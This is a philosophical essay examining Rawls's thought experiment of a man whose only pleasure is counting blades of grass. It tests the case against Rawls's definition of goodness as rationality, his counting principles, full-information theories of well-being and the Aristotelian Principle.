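# Rawls's grass-counter and rational life plans built on trivial ends

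## The man who counts blades of grass, and the theory he was invented to test

The grass-counter is an imaginary man in a thought experiment about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) gives him part of one paragraph in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, which deals mainly with how a just society should distribute liberty, opportunity and wealth. Rawls also needed a general account of what it is for something to be good for a person, and he used the grass-counter to test whether that account would still hold if a psychological assumption he had made alongside it were false. Some philosophers have since used the example to argue that getting what one wants does not always make one better off. Others have used it to ask whether an aim can be irrational in itself, even when the person who has it is not mistaken about anything.

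### The passage

Rawls describes the grass-counter in section 65, on pages 379 and 380 of the revised edition. He asks the reader to imagine "someone whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass" in areas with a definite geometrical shape, such as park squares or trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and has unusual skills, since he makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says little else about him, and gives him no name, no family and no opinion about the value of what he does.

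Rawls immediately concludes that his definition of the good "forces us to admit" that the good for this man is counting blades of grass. He then gives a more accurate version, in which the man's good is determined by a plan that gives counting an especially prominent place. Such a plan leaves the man time to eat, sleep and work for paying clients.

Rawls gives his verdict before he asks whether anyone should believe in such a person. He says it would be surprising if the man existed, and that someone who met him would look for another explanation. Rawls suggests that the man is "peculiarly neurotic" and acquired an aversion to human company early in life, so he counts grass to avoid dealing with people. Because the man is imaginary, Rawls can rule this explanation out by stipulation. He supposes that the man's nature is to enjoy counting and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way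 to alter his condition. Then, Rawls says, a rational plan for the man will surely centre on counting. He will arrange everything else he does around it, and for Rawls that is enough to show that counting is good for him.

Without the man's mathematical skill, a reader could attribute his counting to a limited mind. A few pages earlier, Rawls remarks that a person who can do both algebra and elementary arithmetic will generally prefer algebra. The grass-counter can do hard mathematics, but he enjoys counting, the first thing a child learns to do with numbers. He earns fees for his mathematics, so counting is not the most demanding activity he can do. The fees also support him, so the question of whether other people should do so doesn't arise.

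### Means and final ends

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The grass-counter solves mathematical problems to earn fees, and he uses the fees to buy food and shelter, which keep him fit to go on counting. He counts only because he enjoys it. Counting is therefore his final end, and mathematics, which most people would think the more worthwhile of his two occupations, is a means to it.

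The neurotic in the rival explanation also counts grass all day, but he does it to keep away from people. A locked room might suit him just as well. Rawls has to set this explanation aside because, if it were true, the counting would not be a final end, and we could learn nothing from the example about final ends that look pointless.

Someone with an odd final end still needs ordinary means. Primary goods are Rawls's term for things it is rational to want whatever else one wants, including liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect. The grass-counter plainly needs the first three. He must be free to enter the park, he must find clients, and he must have enough money to spend his afternoons on the lawn.

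### Goodness as rationality

The grass-counter appears in a book about justice because of how Rawls argues for his principles. Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic rules of their society without knowing their own aims in life, a situation he calls the original position. They could not choose sensibly unless they could assume that certain things are worth having whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls therefore needs a theory of a person's good before he has any principles of justice to draw on. He calls it the thin theory, and limits it to the bare essentials so that it will not prejudge what is right. Once he has the principles, he uses them to build a richer account, the full theory.

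Rawls also uses the theory of the good in Part Three of the book, where the grass-counter appears, to address whether a just society would be stable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he argues that what people value in such a society would be congruent with their views about justice. He later decided that an inconsistency in the book required him to recast this argument. Neither the definition of a person's good nor the grass-counter example depends on the argument.

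Rawls builds the definition in three stages and calls the result goodness as rationality. The first stage covers ordinary objects. A good X has, to a higher degree than the average or standard X, the properties it is rational to want in an X, given what people use X's for. A good watch, for example, keeps accurate time and is not too heavy. At this stage it does not matter who will wear it.

At the second stage, something is a good X *for* a particular person when it has the properties that it is rational for that person to want in an X, given their circumstances, abilities and plan of life. "Plan of life" is Rawls's term for a person's ordered system of aims. A watch that is good in general may be useless to a diver. Similarly, most households want a lawn to sit or play on, whereas a good lawn for the grass-counter would presumably have straight edges and blades that are easy to tell apart.

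So far the definition takes the person's aims as given. The third stage adds the condition that the plan of life, or the relevant part of it, must itself be rational. For Rawls, this means roughly that the plan satisfies the principles of rational choice and that the person would choose it from among the plans that satisfy them, after careful reflection and with full knowledge of the facts. If the plan is rational, so are the aims it provides for, and they need no further justification when we judge what is good for that person. The straight-edged lawn is good for the grass-counter in the full sense only if a life arranged around counting grass is rational for him.

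Rawls describes the definition as "purely formal". It contains no list of worthwhile activities, and he says that one cannot derive from it alone what sorts of ends rational plans will contain. The definition alone therefore does not exclude a plan built on counting blades of grass. A theory that began from friendship, knowledge and beauty would have had a reason to exclude the grass-counter from the start, but Rawls had to begin with fewer assumptions about what is worthwhile.

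The definition is still stricter than the view that whatever people want is good for them. In its simplest form, the desire theory of well-being holds that getting what we want is what is good in itself for us (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Rawls asks what a person would choose under demanding conditions, an idea he takes from the nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. For Sidgwick, a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Something he wants only because of a false belief about it may fail this test.

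The definition is not a form of hedonism either, the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. The man's pleasure matters a great deal to the outcome, but as a fact about him that a rational plan for him would have to take into account. Rawls explains even happiness in terms of the plan. With some qualifications, he holds that people are happy when they are successfully carrying out a rational plan, drawn up under more or less favourable conditions, and are reasonably confident that they can complete it. The unfavourable conditions he mentions are harsh natural circumstances and oppressive demands from other people. The grass-counter faces neither, so he could apparently be happy by this standard if he has steady work and access to parks.

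### Well-being and moral worth

The claim that counting is good for the man concerns his well-being, a term that philosophers use more narrowly than "good" is usually used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry illustrates the difference with a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit the people who receive the money, but whether giving it is good for the giver remains an open question.

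Rawls separates calling something good from morally approving of it at the first stage of his definition. One can call somebody a good spy or a good assassin without approving of what spies and assassins do. The speaker means only that the person has the qualities that it is rational for governments or conspirators to want in someone they employ for such work. To decide whether the assassin is a good person, one would have to judge his cause and his motives. Rawls defines moral worth later, using the principles of justice. A good person has, to a higher degree than average, the broadly useful features of moral character that people in the original position would rationally want in one another. Nothing in the story of the grass-counter shows whether he has these features, since he could be kind to his clients or cheat them.

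In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) defends a version of the desire theory and separates well-being from morality more starkly. He holds that if a man wants to push unsuspecting pedestrians in front of buses, satisfying the desire is better for him than not satisfying it, however wrong it is. He also distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from what is useful. A person who longs to insult the owner of the company he works for does better, as far as that desire goes, by doing so, even if it gets him fired from the job that pays for his necessities.

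The pedestrian example is a poor test of a theory of well-being because horror at the act makes it hard to judge whether it benefits the man who does it. Counting grass hurts no one and isn't unjust, so it also meets the condition Rawls adds in his full theory, that rational plans be consistent with the principles of justice. If a reader still feels that something has gone wrong in the grass-counter's life, the reason must be the pointlessness of the activity or the narrowness of the life, not wickedness.

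### What the example is meant to prove

Rawls wanted his definition of a person's good to hold even if the Aristotelian Principle was false. According to this principle, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and the more developed or complex the ability, the more they enjoy using it. Rawls believed the principle, but he expected some readers to regard it as a philosopher's principle with little to support it. His argument runs as follows, though he does not number the steps.

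1. A person's good depends on the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to choose.
2. This definition mentions no particular ends and no general facts about what human beings enjoy.
3. Imagine a man who can do complex things well but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The Aristotelian Principle is not true of him.
4. It is his nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and no feasible change would alter this.
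5. A rational plan for such a man will centre on counting.
6. So, by the definition, counting is good for him.
7. That is an acceptable thing to conclude about such a man.
8. So the definition can be correct even if the Aristotelian Principle is false.

Rawls leaves the seventh and most important step unstated. Steps 1 to 6 show that the definition still *applies* to a person who does not fit the principle, because the usual method gives a definite answer about what his good is. For the definition to be *correct*, that answer must also be right. Rawls's own standard here is reflective equilibrium, meaning that a moral theory should match the judgments people hold after careful reflection. By that standard, a reader who is certain that counting grass does the man no good can accept the first six steps and conclude that the definition is false, because it implies that counting is good for him.

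Rawls offers no direct reply to this, though his talk of being forced to admit the result suggests that he knew how it would sound. The fourth step makes the result easier to accept. If the man would enjoy no other occupation, and this cannot be changed, it is hard to name a better life that he is missing. Rawls also grants, in an earlier section, that a plan can be the rational one for a person without being good "judged absolutely", because the alternatives were worse. So one can agree that counting belongs at the centre of this man's plan and still think him unlucky. Critics will answer that the least bad option open to someone need not benefit him, and I do not think the passage alone can settle that.

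The example is not evidence against the Aristotelian Principle either, because the man is imaginary. Even a few real exceptions would not refute the principle, since it describes a tendency. Rawls still relies on it, together with other general facts about human needs and social life, to explain why friendship, meaningful work, the pursuit of knowledge and the enjoyment of beauty are goods for people as they actually are. If the principle were false, his definition of good would still stand, but he would lose much of his explanation of why rational plans tend to include those things and rarely include counting grass.

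Readers sometimes take the passage to make stronger claims than it does. Rawls does not say that the man is admirable. Admirable traits belong to what he calls the excellences, characteristics such as wit, grace and imagination that it is rational for everyone to want a person to have, and he does not count a passion for grass among them. Nor does he say that such people exist; he calls the case fanciful. He also does not say that counting grass is as good an aim as any other for people in general. For Rawls, something is a human good only if it meets the definition for persons generally, and a man whose nature differs from almost everybody else's gives no reason to think that counting grass meets it.

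### How retellings change the case

The grass-counter is now better known from summaries than from Rawls's original paragraph, and the summaries tend to leave things out. Bruckner introduces him as "Rawls' fellow who desires to count the blades of grass" and treats him as the classic example of a quirky desire, Bruckner's term for a desire whose object other people find baffling. Wanting to count does not imply that the man enjoys counting, or that he enjoys nothing else, and Bruckner omits the clause about his unalterable nature.

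The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* gives the grass-counter "a crazy aim in life" and adds that he accepts that his totals are of no use and interest no one. These additions suit the entry's purpose of showing that an irrational desire might survive criticism by facts and logic. Rawls's man may well know that his totals are useless, but Rawls never says so, and the entry's short description omits the pleasure he does mention.

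These changes matter because an objection that succeeds against a man who merely wants to count grass may fail against the original figure, who gets pleasure from counting and from nothing else. A hedonist can accept that the original figure is better off counting than doing anything else, but would see no benefit in counting for a man who wanted to do it and felt nothing while he did.

Dropping the clause about his nature matters at least as much, because the clause affects whether full information would remove his desire to count grass. Bruckner describes a tempting argument that the desire would disappear if the man knew everything about himself, his capacities and his alternatives. This is quite plausible for a man who simply has a strange desire, since he may never have tried chess, or may have forgotten how much he used to like company. But Rawls's man would learn that he would not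 enjoy chess, company or the mathematics he does for a living, and that no feasible treatment would change this, so the information would give him no reason to stop counting.

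## Whether the plan passes Rawls's tests of rational choice

Rawls is sure that a rational plan for the grass-counter would centre on counting, but he does not test the plan against his own definition of a rational plan. Under that definition, the plan must be consistent with the principles of rational choice, and the man must be someone who would choose it with deliberative rationality, Rawls's term for careful and fully informed reflection. A critic can therefore fault the plan by showing that it breaks one of the principles, or that the man would drop it if he thought carefully and knew enough.

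The three simplest principles are effective means, inclusiveness and greater likelihood. Rawls calls them counting principles because a person applies them by more or less counting the aims a plan would achieve, or estimating its chances of achieving them, without weighing how strongly he wants each one.

### A day on the lawn

Rawls gives no figures for the man's day, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the man is awake for 16 hours, needs $100 a day to live on and earns $50 an hour from mathematics. Two hours of work cover his needs. Eating and looking after himself take another two, which leaves 12 hours for counting. Under this basic plan, he counts 1,500 blades an hour, or 18,000 a day.

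Under the tool plan, he works a third hour each day and spends the extra 50 on hiring a tool, perhaps a frame that divides the turf into small cells. This leaves him only 11 hours on the lawn, but he counts 2,000 blades an hour, for a total of 22,000 a day.

The principle of effective means applies when several courses of action differ only as ways of achieving the same objective. Rawls holds that a person should then achieve the objective with the least expenditure of means or, if the means are fixed, achieve as much of it as possible. The man's fixed means are his 16 hours. If he wants to count as many blades as he can, he should hire the tool, because it gains him 4,000 blades a day. The tool is worth hiring for this purpose if it raises his rate above about 1,636 blades an hour (18,000 divided by 11). If he wants to spend as much time as possible enjoying the counting, he should keep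 to the basic plan however fast the tool is, because the plan gives him an extra hour of counting.

So we need to know exactly what the man wants before we can apply even the simplest principle to him. Rawls's description suggests that he wants the enjoyment, although someone might also enjoy counting more when it goes quickly. Either way, the principle can only show that he is pursuing his end wastefully, and it gives no ground for objecting to the end itself.

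### Adding chess

Under the principle of inclusiveness, one plan is better than another if it would achieve all the other plan's aims and at least one more. Rawls gives the example of a traveller choosing between Rome and Paris. If she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and some other things she wants to do, she should go to Paris.

Suppose the grass-counter could learn to enjoy chess and would like to play for two hours a day. This changes Rawls's case, which stipulates that the man can enjoy nothing but counting. If the two hours come out of the basic plan, he counts for 10 hours and reaches 15,000 blades, 3,000 fewer than before. Neither plan achieves everything the other does, so inclusiveness does not rank them.

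| Plan | Mathematics | Eating and care | Chess | Counting | Blades counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 hours | 2 hours | none | 12 hours | 18,000 |
| Tool | 3 hours | 2 hours | none | 11 hours | 22,000 |
| Chess | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 15,000 |
| Tool and chess | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours | 18,000 |

The last row shows that inclusiveness can give the man a reason to reject a life of nothing but counting. The plan with both the tool and chess lets him count the same 18,000 blades as the basic plan and also play a game he enjoys, so if he cares about his total, he should prefer it to the basic plan. He still has no such reason to prefer it to the tool plan, which lets him count 4,000 more blades.

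These results also depend on how the man describes his aim. Rawls says that in applying the principles we take our aims "as we are inclined to describe them". If the man wants only to count some grass every day, he achieves that as fully on the chess plan as on the basic plan. Learning chess then achieves a further aim without sacrificing the first, so he ought to learn it. Rawls suggests that someone who cannot decide between two plans should look for a fuller description of what he wants, which may show that one plan includes the other. Here a fuller description has the opposite effect, because once the man says that he wants to count as much as possible, the chess plan no longer includes the basic one.

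When the choice is about a whole life, a further difficulty is that the man does not yet want to play chess and may have no reason to cultivate the desire. Rawls raises this objection himself, imagining someone who says that he misses nothing by never acquiring wider interests. Rawls gives two considerations in reply. First, happiness depends partly on the proportion of a person's aims that he achieves. If someone has two aims and will achieve one of them, adding a third that he will also achieve raises the proportion from one half to two thirds. But Rawls notes an exception for people whose existing aims are all safely provided for. A grass-counter with steady clients and an open park has one main aim and achieves it every day, so the proportion cannot rise. Second, the Aristotelian Principle leads most people to want more varied and complex activities, but it is not true of this man. Neither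 consideration gives him a reason to widen his interests.

The man, as Rawls describes him, would get no enjoyment from two hours of chess. Inclusiveness could be a reason against his plan only if he wanted, or could come to want, something else that he could fit in without counting less grass.

The principle of greater likelihood is easier to satisfy. It applies when two plans serve roughly the same aims, and one is more likely to achieve some of them and no less likely to achieve the rest. Suppose mowers interrupt the grass-counter one day in five in one park and one day in twenty in another, and the parks are otherwise alike. He should go to the second. This principle too helps him arrange his counting but gives him no reason to give it up.

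### The plans that remain

The counting principles reject some plans but leave several of the best unranked against one another. Rawls calls this group the maximal class. Mandle (2014), in *Counting principles*, describes the principles as formal, meaning that they concern a plan's structure and do not dictate its content. Satisfying them is necessary but not sufficient for a plan to be rational.

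In the chess example, if the man cares about his total, only the tool plan and the tool-and-chess plan remain of the four. The tool plan beats the basic plan, and the tool-and-chess plan beats both the basic plan and the chess plan. If he cares about time on the lawn instead, the basic plan and the chess plan remain. Rawls describes the maximal class a little too strongly when he says that each of its members is superior to every plan outside it. The tool plan isn't superior to the chess plan by any of the three principles, since it has no chess in it. The idea still works if the class is defined as every plan that no other plan beats.

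On either version of the man's aim, at least one plan without chess remains in the class. If chess gives him no pleasure, as Rawls stipulates, only plans without chess are serious candidates. A life centred on counting grass therefore passes the counting principles.

Rawls is less comfortable with this kind of result later in the book, where he discusses people who subordinate everything to a single end. He mentions Ignatius of Loyola, for whom the service of God was the only standard for weighing other aims, and Thomas Aquinas, who allowed play and amusement as long as they did not hinder the final end. The grass-counter's plan makes room for eating and sleeping in much the same way. Rawls concedes that such a plan does not violate the counting principles, but says that it "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". He thinks that people have many kinds of aim, and that someone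 who makes them all serve one end for the sake of a tidy way to decide disfigures himself.

This criticism would apply to a man who could enjoy chess and friendship and gave up both to count, but it is harder to apply to one who enjoys nothing else. Even so, Rawls evidently thinks a plan can satisfy his simplest principles and still be mad, so a great deal depends on the second condition.

### Choosing with deliberative rationality

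When the principles leave more than one plan, Rawls says, a person has to choose by judging what he wants most. The standard for this choice is deliberative rationality. Under this standard, the person reasons without error and has no misconceptions about what he really wants. He knows his situation and the consequences of each plan accurately and completely, and he imagines what it would be like to carry each one out. The plan he would choose under these conditions is objectively rational for him and determines his real good. A plan he chooses sensibly using the information he actually has is only subjectively rational.

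A grass-counter might have good evidence for the false belief that nobody could teach him to enjoy chess. His plan would then be subjectively rational, and he would have no reason to reproach himself. But counting might be a smaller part of his real good than he supposes.

Rawls says a person should deliberate until the likely improvement in his plan is just worth the time and effort. If the grass-counter spent an hour looking for a counting tool, he would count 1,500 fewer blades, but finding one would let him count 4,000 more a day, so the search is probably worthwhile if he cares about the total. Rawls also allows someone who dislikes deliberating to do little of it, provided he is prepared to accept the consequences.

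The invented schedule does worse when we consider the whole of the man's life. Rawls holds that a person should not care less about a future period merely because it is in the future, and that, other things equal, he should arrange the earlier stages of life to permit a happy life later. The man in the example earns exactly what he spends, so he will have no savings when he is too old to solve problems for a fee, and he may have to leave the lawn to look for money. He ought to work longer hours while he can. This is a good objection to counting for 12 hours a day at the age of thirty, but it does not affect a plan that centres on counting and includes a pension.

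He might also look back at seventy and wish he had been a different sort of person. Rawls allows that someone who has followed the best plan open to him may regret the circumstances that made it best, and may even wish he had never been born. His regret would count against the plan only if he came to believe that another choice would have been more rational at the time.

The man makes the final choice himself, so Rawls's confidence about the outcome depends on an assumption about what the man would choose. Rawls stipulates that counting is the only thing the man enjoys, which leaves open whether he wants anything besides enjoyment. With full knowledge, he might prefer to spend his days on mathematics that bored him, because the results would help other people or because he wanted to have proved something difficult. His good would then centre on mathematics. Rawls presumably means us to imagine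 a man with no such wish, and in that case Rawls's confidence seems reasonable.

### Criticising the aim

The counting principles take a person's aims as he describes them, but Rawls allows some criticism of the aims themselves. He presents this criticism as part of deliberation, a way of finding out how much we really want something.

An aim is open to criticism if nobody could achieve it. Rawls's example is a mathematician who tries to prove that π is an algebraic number, meaning a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians have proved that it is not. The attempt might lead to useful discoveries, but once the mathematician realised the proposition was false, he would no longer aim to prove it.

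Counting blades of grass is possible, but some versions of the aim can't be achieved. If a park held nine million blades, the man would need 500 days to count them at 18,000 a day, and by then the grass he counted first would have grown, died or been mown. He would have to give up any aim of finding out exactly how many blades were in the park on a given morning, but he could go on counting for its own sake.

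Rawls also calls a desire that depends on a false belief irrational to the degree that the falsehood makes the plan impossible to carry out or keeps the person from adopting a better one. His man wants to count grass for its own sake, so his desire doesn't depend on a belief that counting is useful, as it would if he counted because he thought the parks department needed his totals. The belief most likely to matter in his case is that he would enjoy nothing else. If it were false, it would keep him from better plans and so make his desire irrational by Rawls's criterion, but Rawls stipulates that it is true.

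Finally, Rawls considers how a person came to have a desire. He mentions desires that arise from overgeneralisation or accidental associations, aversions developed when people are too young to correct them, and wants made unusually urgent by earlier deprivation or anxiety. His suggestion that the grass-counter might have acquired an aversion to company early in life fits this description well. But Rawls says that a desire with an unfortunate origin may still fit into a rational plan and greatly help a person to carry it out, and that it is then "perfectly rational after all". The origin matters because someone who learns about it may find that he wants the thing less. A man who realised that he had taken up counting to escape other children at school might lose interest in it, or might find that he now loved it.

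All three kinds of criticism therefore depend on facts that could change the man's mind. None allows a critic to say that counting grass is simply not worth doing. Philosophers who believe that people have reasons that do not depend on what they want can criticise the aim more directly, but Rawls does not use such reasons here.

### Whether full information would change his mind

Rawls acknowledges that he owes his remarks on the origins of desires to the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt, who later developed his own test, cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt defines "good" as rational to desire, meaning that one would still desire the thing after "value-free reflection". In this reflection, a person draws on the science of his day, factual claims backed by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. He repeatedly and vividly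 represents to himself every piece of this information that might affect his desires in a specific way.

Because the reflection is value-free, nobody may tell the grass-counter that he is wasting his life. He can remind himself that no one will use his totals, that the mowers come on Thursday, and that 12 hours a day amounts to 4,380 hours a year, and then see whether he still wants to count. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's qualification that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeating such thoughts would diminish it. The book's chapter on Brandt, *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, objects that this separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't explain which desires are rational. The objection has some force here, because two men might count grass for the same reasons and know the same facts, and if thinking about the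 mowers happened to bore one of them, only his desire would be irrational.

The philosopher Peter Railton defines a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In the formula Bruckner quotes, a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of errors of thought. Bruckner also notes, as many writers do not, that Railton himself distinguishes this notion from an individual's welfare.

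The two tests can give different results. If the grass-counter counts to find out how many blades a lawn has, he might lose the desire once fully informed, because he would already know the number. His informed adviser would also know it, but could still want the actual man, who doesn't, to enjoy finding out. If he simply likes counting, knowing the number in advance might make no difference on either test.

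People who expect the grass-counter's desire to disappear are relying on a familiar experience, in which someone learns a fact and his desire seems to improve. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives some examples. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink what is in his glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. It is natural to think that the grass-counter's desire would improve in the same way if he fully understood what grass-counting involved and what else he could be doing.

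But in Loeb's examples the person is wrong about what he wants, as when he thinks the poison is water or mistakes the attorney for the accused. The grass-counter knows that he is counting grass. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives a somewhat closer example, in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She may know the man well and still be wrong about what the marriage will be like. A person who had just decided to devote his life to counting grass could make a similar mistake, but Rawls's man has tried it and enjoys it.

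Bruckner doubts that full information would remove such desires. Philosophers usually imagine that people with quirky desires have all the relevant facts and value something others consider worthless. Bruckner argues that if a desire did not come from missing facts or faulty inference, more facts and better reasoning will not remove it. He cites Velleman's related point that Brandt ignores every therapy for desires that does not work by providing information. Velleman thinks it unlikely that the desires that survive Brandt's procedure would be exactly the ones we have no interest in criticising. A lonely grass-counter might change more after a month among affectionate people than after learning more facts about grass.

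Velleman's point seems right, but Bruckner's argument is less secure. A desire that did not begin with a mistake may still fade when someone thinks about it vividly and often enough. People who started smoking fully aware of the risks have sometimes quit after a long look at a photograph of a diseased lung. We cannot infer from the cause of an ordinary man's passion for counting whether it would fade in this way, because that depends on his psychology.

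Rawls nearly settles the answer for his own grass-counter by supposing that there is no feasible way to alter the man's condition. But no one could feasibly give him perfectly vivid knowledge of every alternative, so such knowledge might conceivably destroy his pleasure in counting even though no real treatment would. By Brandt's test, counting would then not be good for him. His informed adviser might still recommend it, because the actual man would go on enjoying counting and would have nothing to put in its place.

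### Whether anyone could compare the lives

These tests assume that a fully informed person could survey the possible lives and say which one he preferred. Rawls likewise supposes that the person can compare any two plans and work out which he prefers or whether he is indifferent, and, for simplicity, that exactly one plan would rank highest.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that such comparisons are possible. She begins with choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever we choose, we will become somewhat different people who value different things, so it is unclear whose likes and dislikes should decide.

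Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, sets out two objections that she develops. One is about the adviser's authority. To understand every option, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack, and so may come to care about things that the person does not. A man without empathy may be unmoved by what his empathetic adviser wants, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would like it. The grass-counter could be in this position. An adviser who knew from experience what friendship was like might want it for him, but he would get nothing from it.

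The other objection is that there could be no such adviser. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easy because eating one does not change a person's tastes. But to fully appreciate either a life of sympathetic attention to others or a life of determined insensitivity, a person must already have a certain character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no settled personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard such an adviser is to imagine, but does not prove that one is impossible.

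Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. The pseudonymous essayist gwern reconstructs his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the judge has not lived a life, he may lack information that only living it could give him. If he lives all the lives and remembers them, he brings to each one knowledge that its ordinary owner would not have. Someone who counts grass with memories of raising children and conducting orchestras does not learn what counting is like for a man who has never enjoyed anything else. The judge could instead forget each life before he begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But then his verdicts come from different points of view and may conflict. Sobel's deeper objection, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations these theories remove have a "fundamental role in shaping our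 capacity to value" as we do.

Defenders of informed-desire theories have several replies. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among his motivations, so the informed judge is not limited to the person's present likes and dislikes. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. Campbell's proposal is the easiest to combine with Rawls's theory, which already accepts that principles leave some plans unranked. If full information also left some unranked, Rawls would have to drop the simplifying assumption that there is always a single best plan, but he could keep the rest of the theory.

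A theory could also require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options, and that she might accept a standard based on what the person is capable of knowing. How much knowledge to require depends on why knowledge matters, which David Enoch argues these theories struggle to explain. In a passage a reader quotes in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, Enoch observes that we check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the reading on the watch *made* it a certain time, flat batteries would not matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for him, it is not obvious why we should correct his desires first.

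Rawls partly answers this. He says that in the thin theory, knowing the facts is valuable because it helps people carry out rational plans successfully, and he attributes no value to true beliefs for their own sake. On this view, the grass-counter needs to know about mowers, parks and his own capacity for pleasure, because mistakes about these could spoil his plan or keep him from seeing a better one. It is much less clear that he needs to know what it is like to conduct an orchestra.

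Comparing lives is less difficult for the grass-counter than for almost anyone else. Most people could come to love several very different lives, each of which would change how they saw the others, but he would enjoy only one. An adviser who acquired a taste for music to judge a musical life would learn what that life was like for someone else, because nothing could give the grass-counter that taste. If Rosati and Sobel are right, Rawls must change his account of deliberative rationality before he can use it to define the good of people in general. But their arguments give the grass-counter little reason to think he has chosen wrongly, at least if enjoyment is what he wants from a life.

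### What other people may demand of him

Justice sets one further limit on the grass-counter's plan, whether or not the plan is rational for him. He may count in a public park, but he may not fence off a lawn to keep children from trampling the blades. The strength of his desire to finish a square gives him no claim against people who want to play football on it.

The same rule protects the grass-counter from interference by his neighbours. Rawls argues that a majority has no right to suppress conduct that injures no one, however intensely it dislikes that conduct. Other people may advise the man to do something more worthwhile, but he is free to ignore them.

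The grass-counter also has to support himself. In his 1988 essay *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and are not entitled to public funds. He proposed that people who are unwilling to work could not also claim public support, because their extra leisure would count as equivalent to the least advantaged group's share of primary goods.

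The counting principles alone would allow the grass-counter to live like the surfers. If the public gave him 100 a day, he could give up mathematics and count for 14 hours a day, reaching 21,000 blades. He would spend more time on the lawn and count more blades than under the basic plan, so by the principle of effective means he should take the money. On Rawls's later view, taking it would be unfair to the people who paid for it, so if he is able to work he must keep solving mathematical problems for about two hours a day.

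## The Aristotelian Principle and the evidence for it

Rawls uses the Aristotelian Principle to explain why hardly anyone plans a life around counting grass, which the rules of rational choice do not explain. He states it as a claim about "realized capacities", meaning abilities that people were born with or have acquired by training. Other things equal, people like using these abilities, and they like it more when an ability is further developed or more complex.

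Rawls's principle joins two claims that rest on different evidence. The enjoyment claim is that people like using the abilities they have. The complexity claim is that they enjoy an activity more as they get better at it, and that of two activities they do equally well, they prefer the one that requires more and finer distinctions. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and someone who knows algebra would rather study it than arithmetic.

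Aristotle never states the principle, but Rawls named it after him because the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes many pleasures as coming from exercising our faculties, not only from making up for a lack, as when a hungry person eats. Rawls thinks John Stuart Mill came very close to stating the principle in *Utilitarianism*.

Rawls suggests that complex activities might be more enjoyable because they offer variety and novelty, leave room for ingenuity, and bring the pleasures of anticipation and surprise. They also allow a personal style, which is recognisable in a chess grandmaster's play but has little place in counting grass, where every correct count of the same lawn gives the same number. He leaves open whether these considerations explain the principle or only spell out what it means.

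### Chains of activities

It is often hard to say which of two activities is more complex. Rawls mostly relies on intuition, but he identifies one clear case by adapting the principle of inclusiveness from his rules of rational choice. An activity is more complex than another if it uses all the other's skills and some further ones. Activities related in this way form a chain, and people who take up one of them tend to move up to the more complex ones.

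A child who can count might learn to add, then to multiply, then to solve equations. Another might go from counting to keeping time on a drum, because several chains can start from the same activity. The chains do not rank drumming against algebra, since each uses skills the other lacks. Strictly, they do not rank chess above checkers either, because checkers players learn to spot runs of successive jumps, which have no counterpart in chess. Rawls's own example therefore depends on the intuitive idea of complexity.

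Rawls argues that people eventually stop developing an ability because, although using a greater ability brings more satisfaction, acquiring it also brings more strain. Suppose, using hypothetical units, that successive levels of skill at chess add 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of enjoyment, while the strain of reaching and keeping each level is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units. The player should stop after the third level, which adds 6 units of enjoyment for 5 of strain, because the fourth would add only 4 for 7. A less gifted player might get only 5 units of enjoyment from the first level and 2 from the second, which still takes 3 units of strain. She would stop after the first level and never acquire the desires that more complex play might have given her.

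Rawls also describes a companion effect. We enjoy watching someone use a well-trained ability, and watching makes us want to do the same thing ourselves, provided we find the ability latent in our own nature. For example, a child who hears a good violinist may ask for lessons.

Rawls says that the principle describes a tendency, which other motives can override. Someone who fears failing in public, for example, may stick to what is easy. But Rawls thinks the tendency is fairly strong, and that people will find their culture dull and empty if their institutions make no room for it. As evidence, he points to the way religious devotions, practical matters and even pastimes grow more and more intricate, and to the spontaneous play of children and animals.

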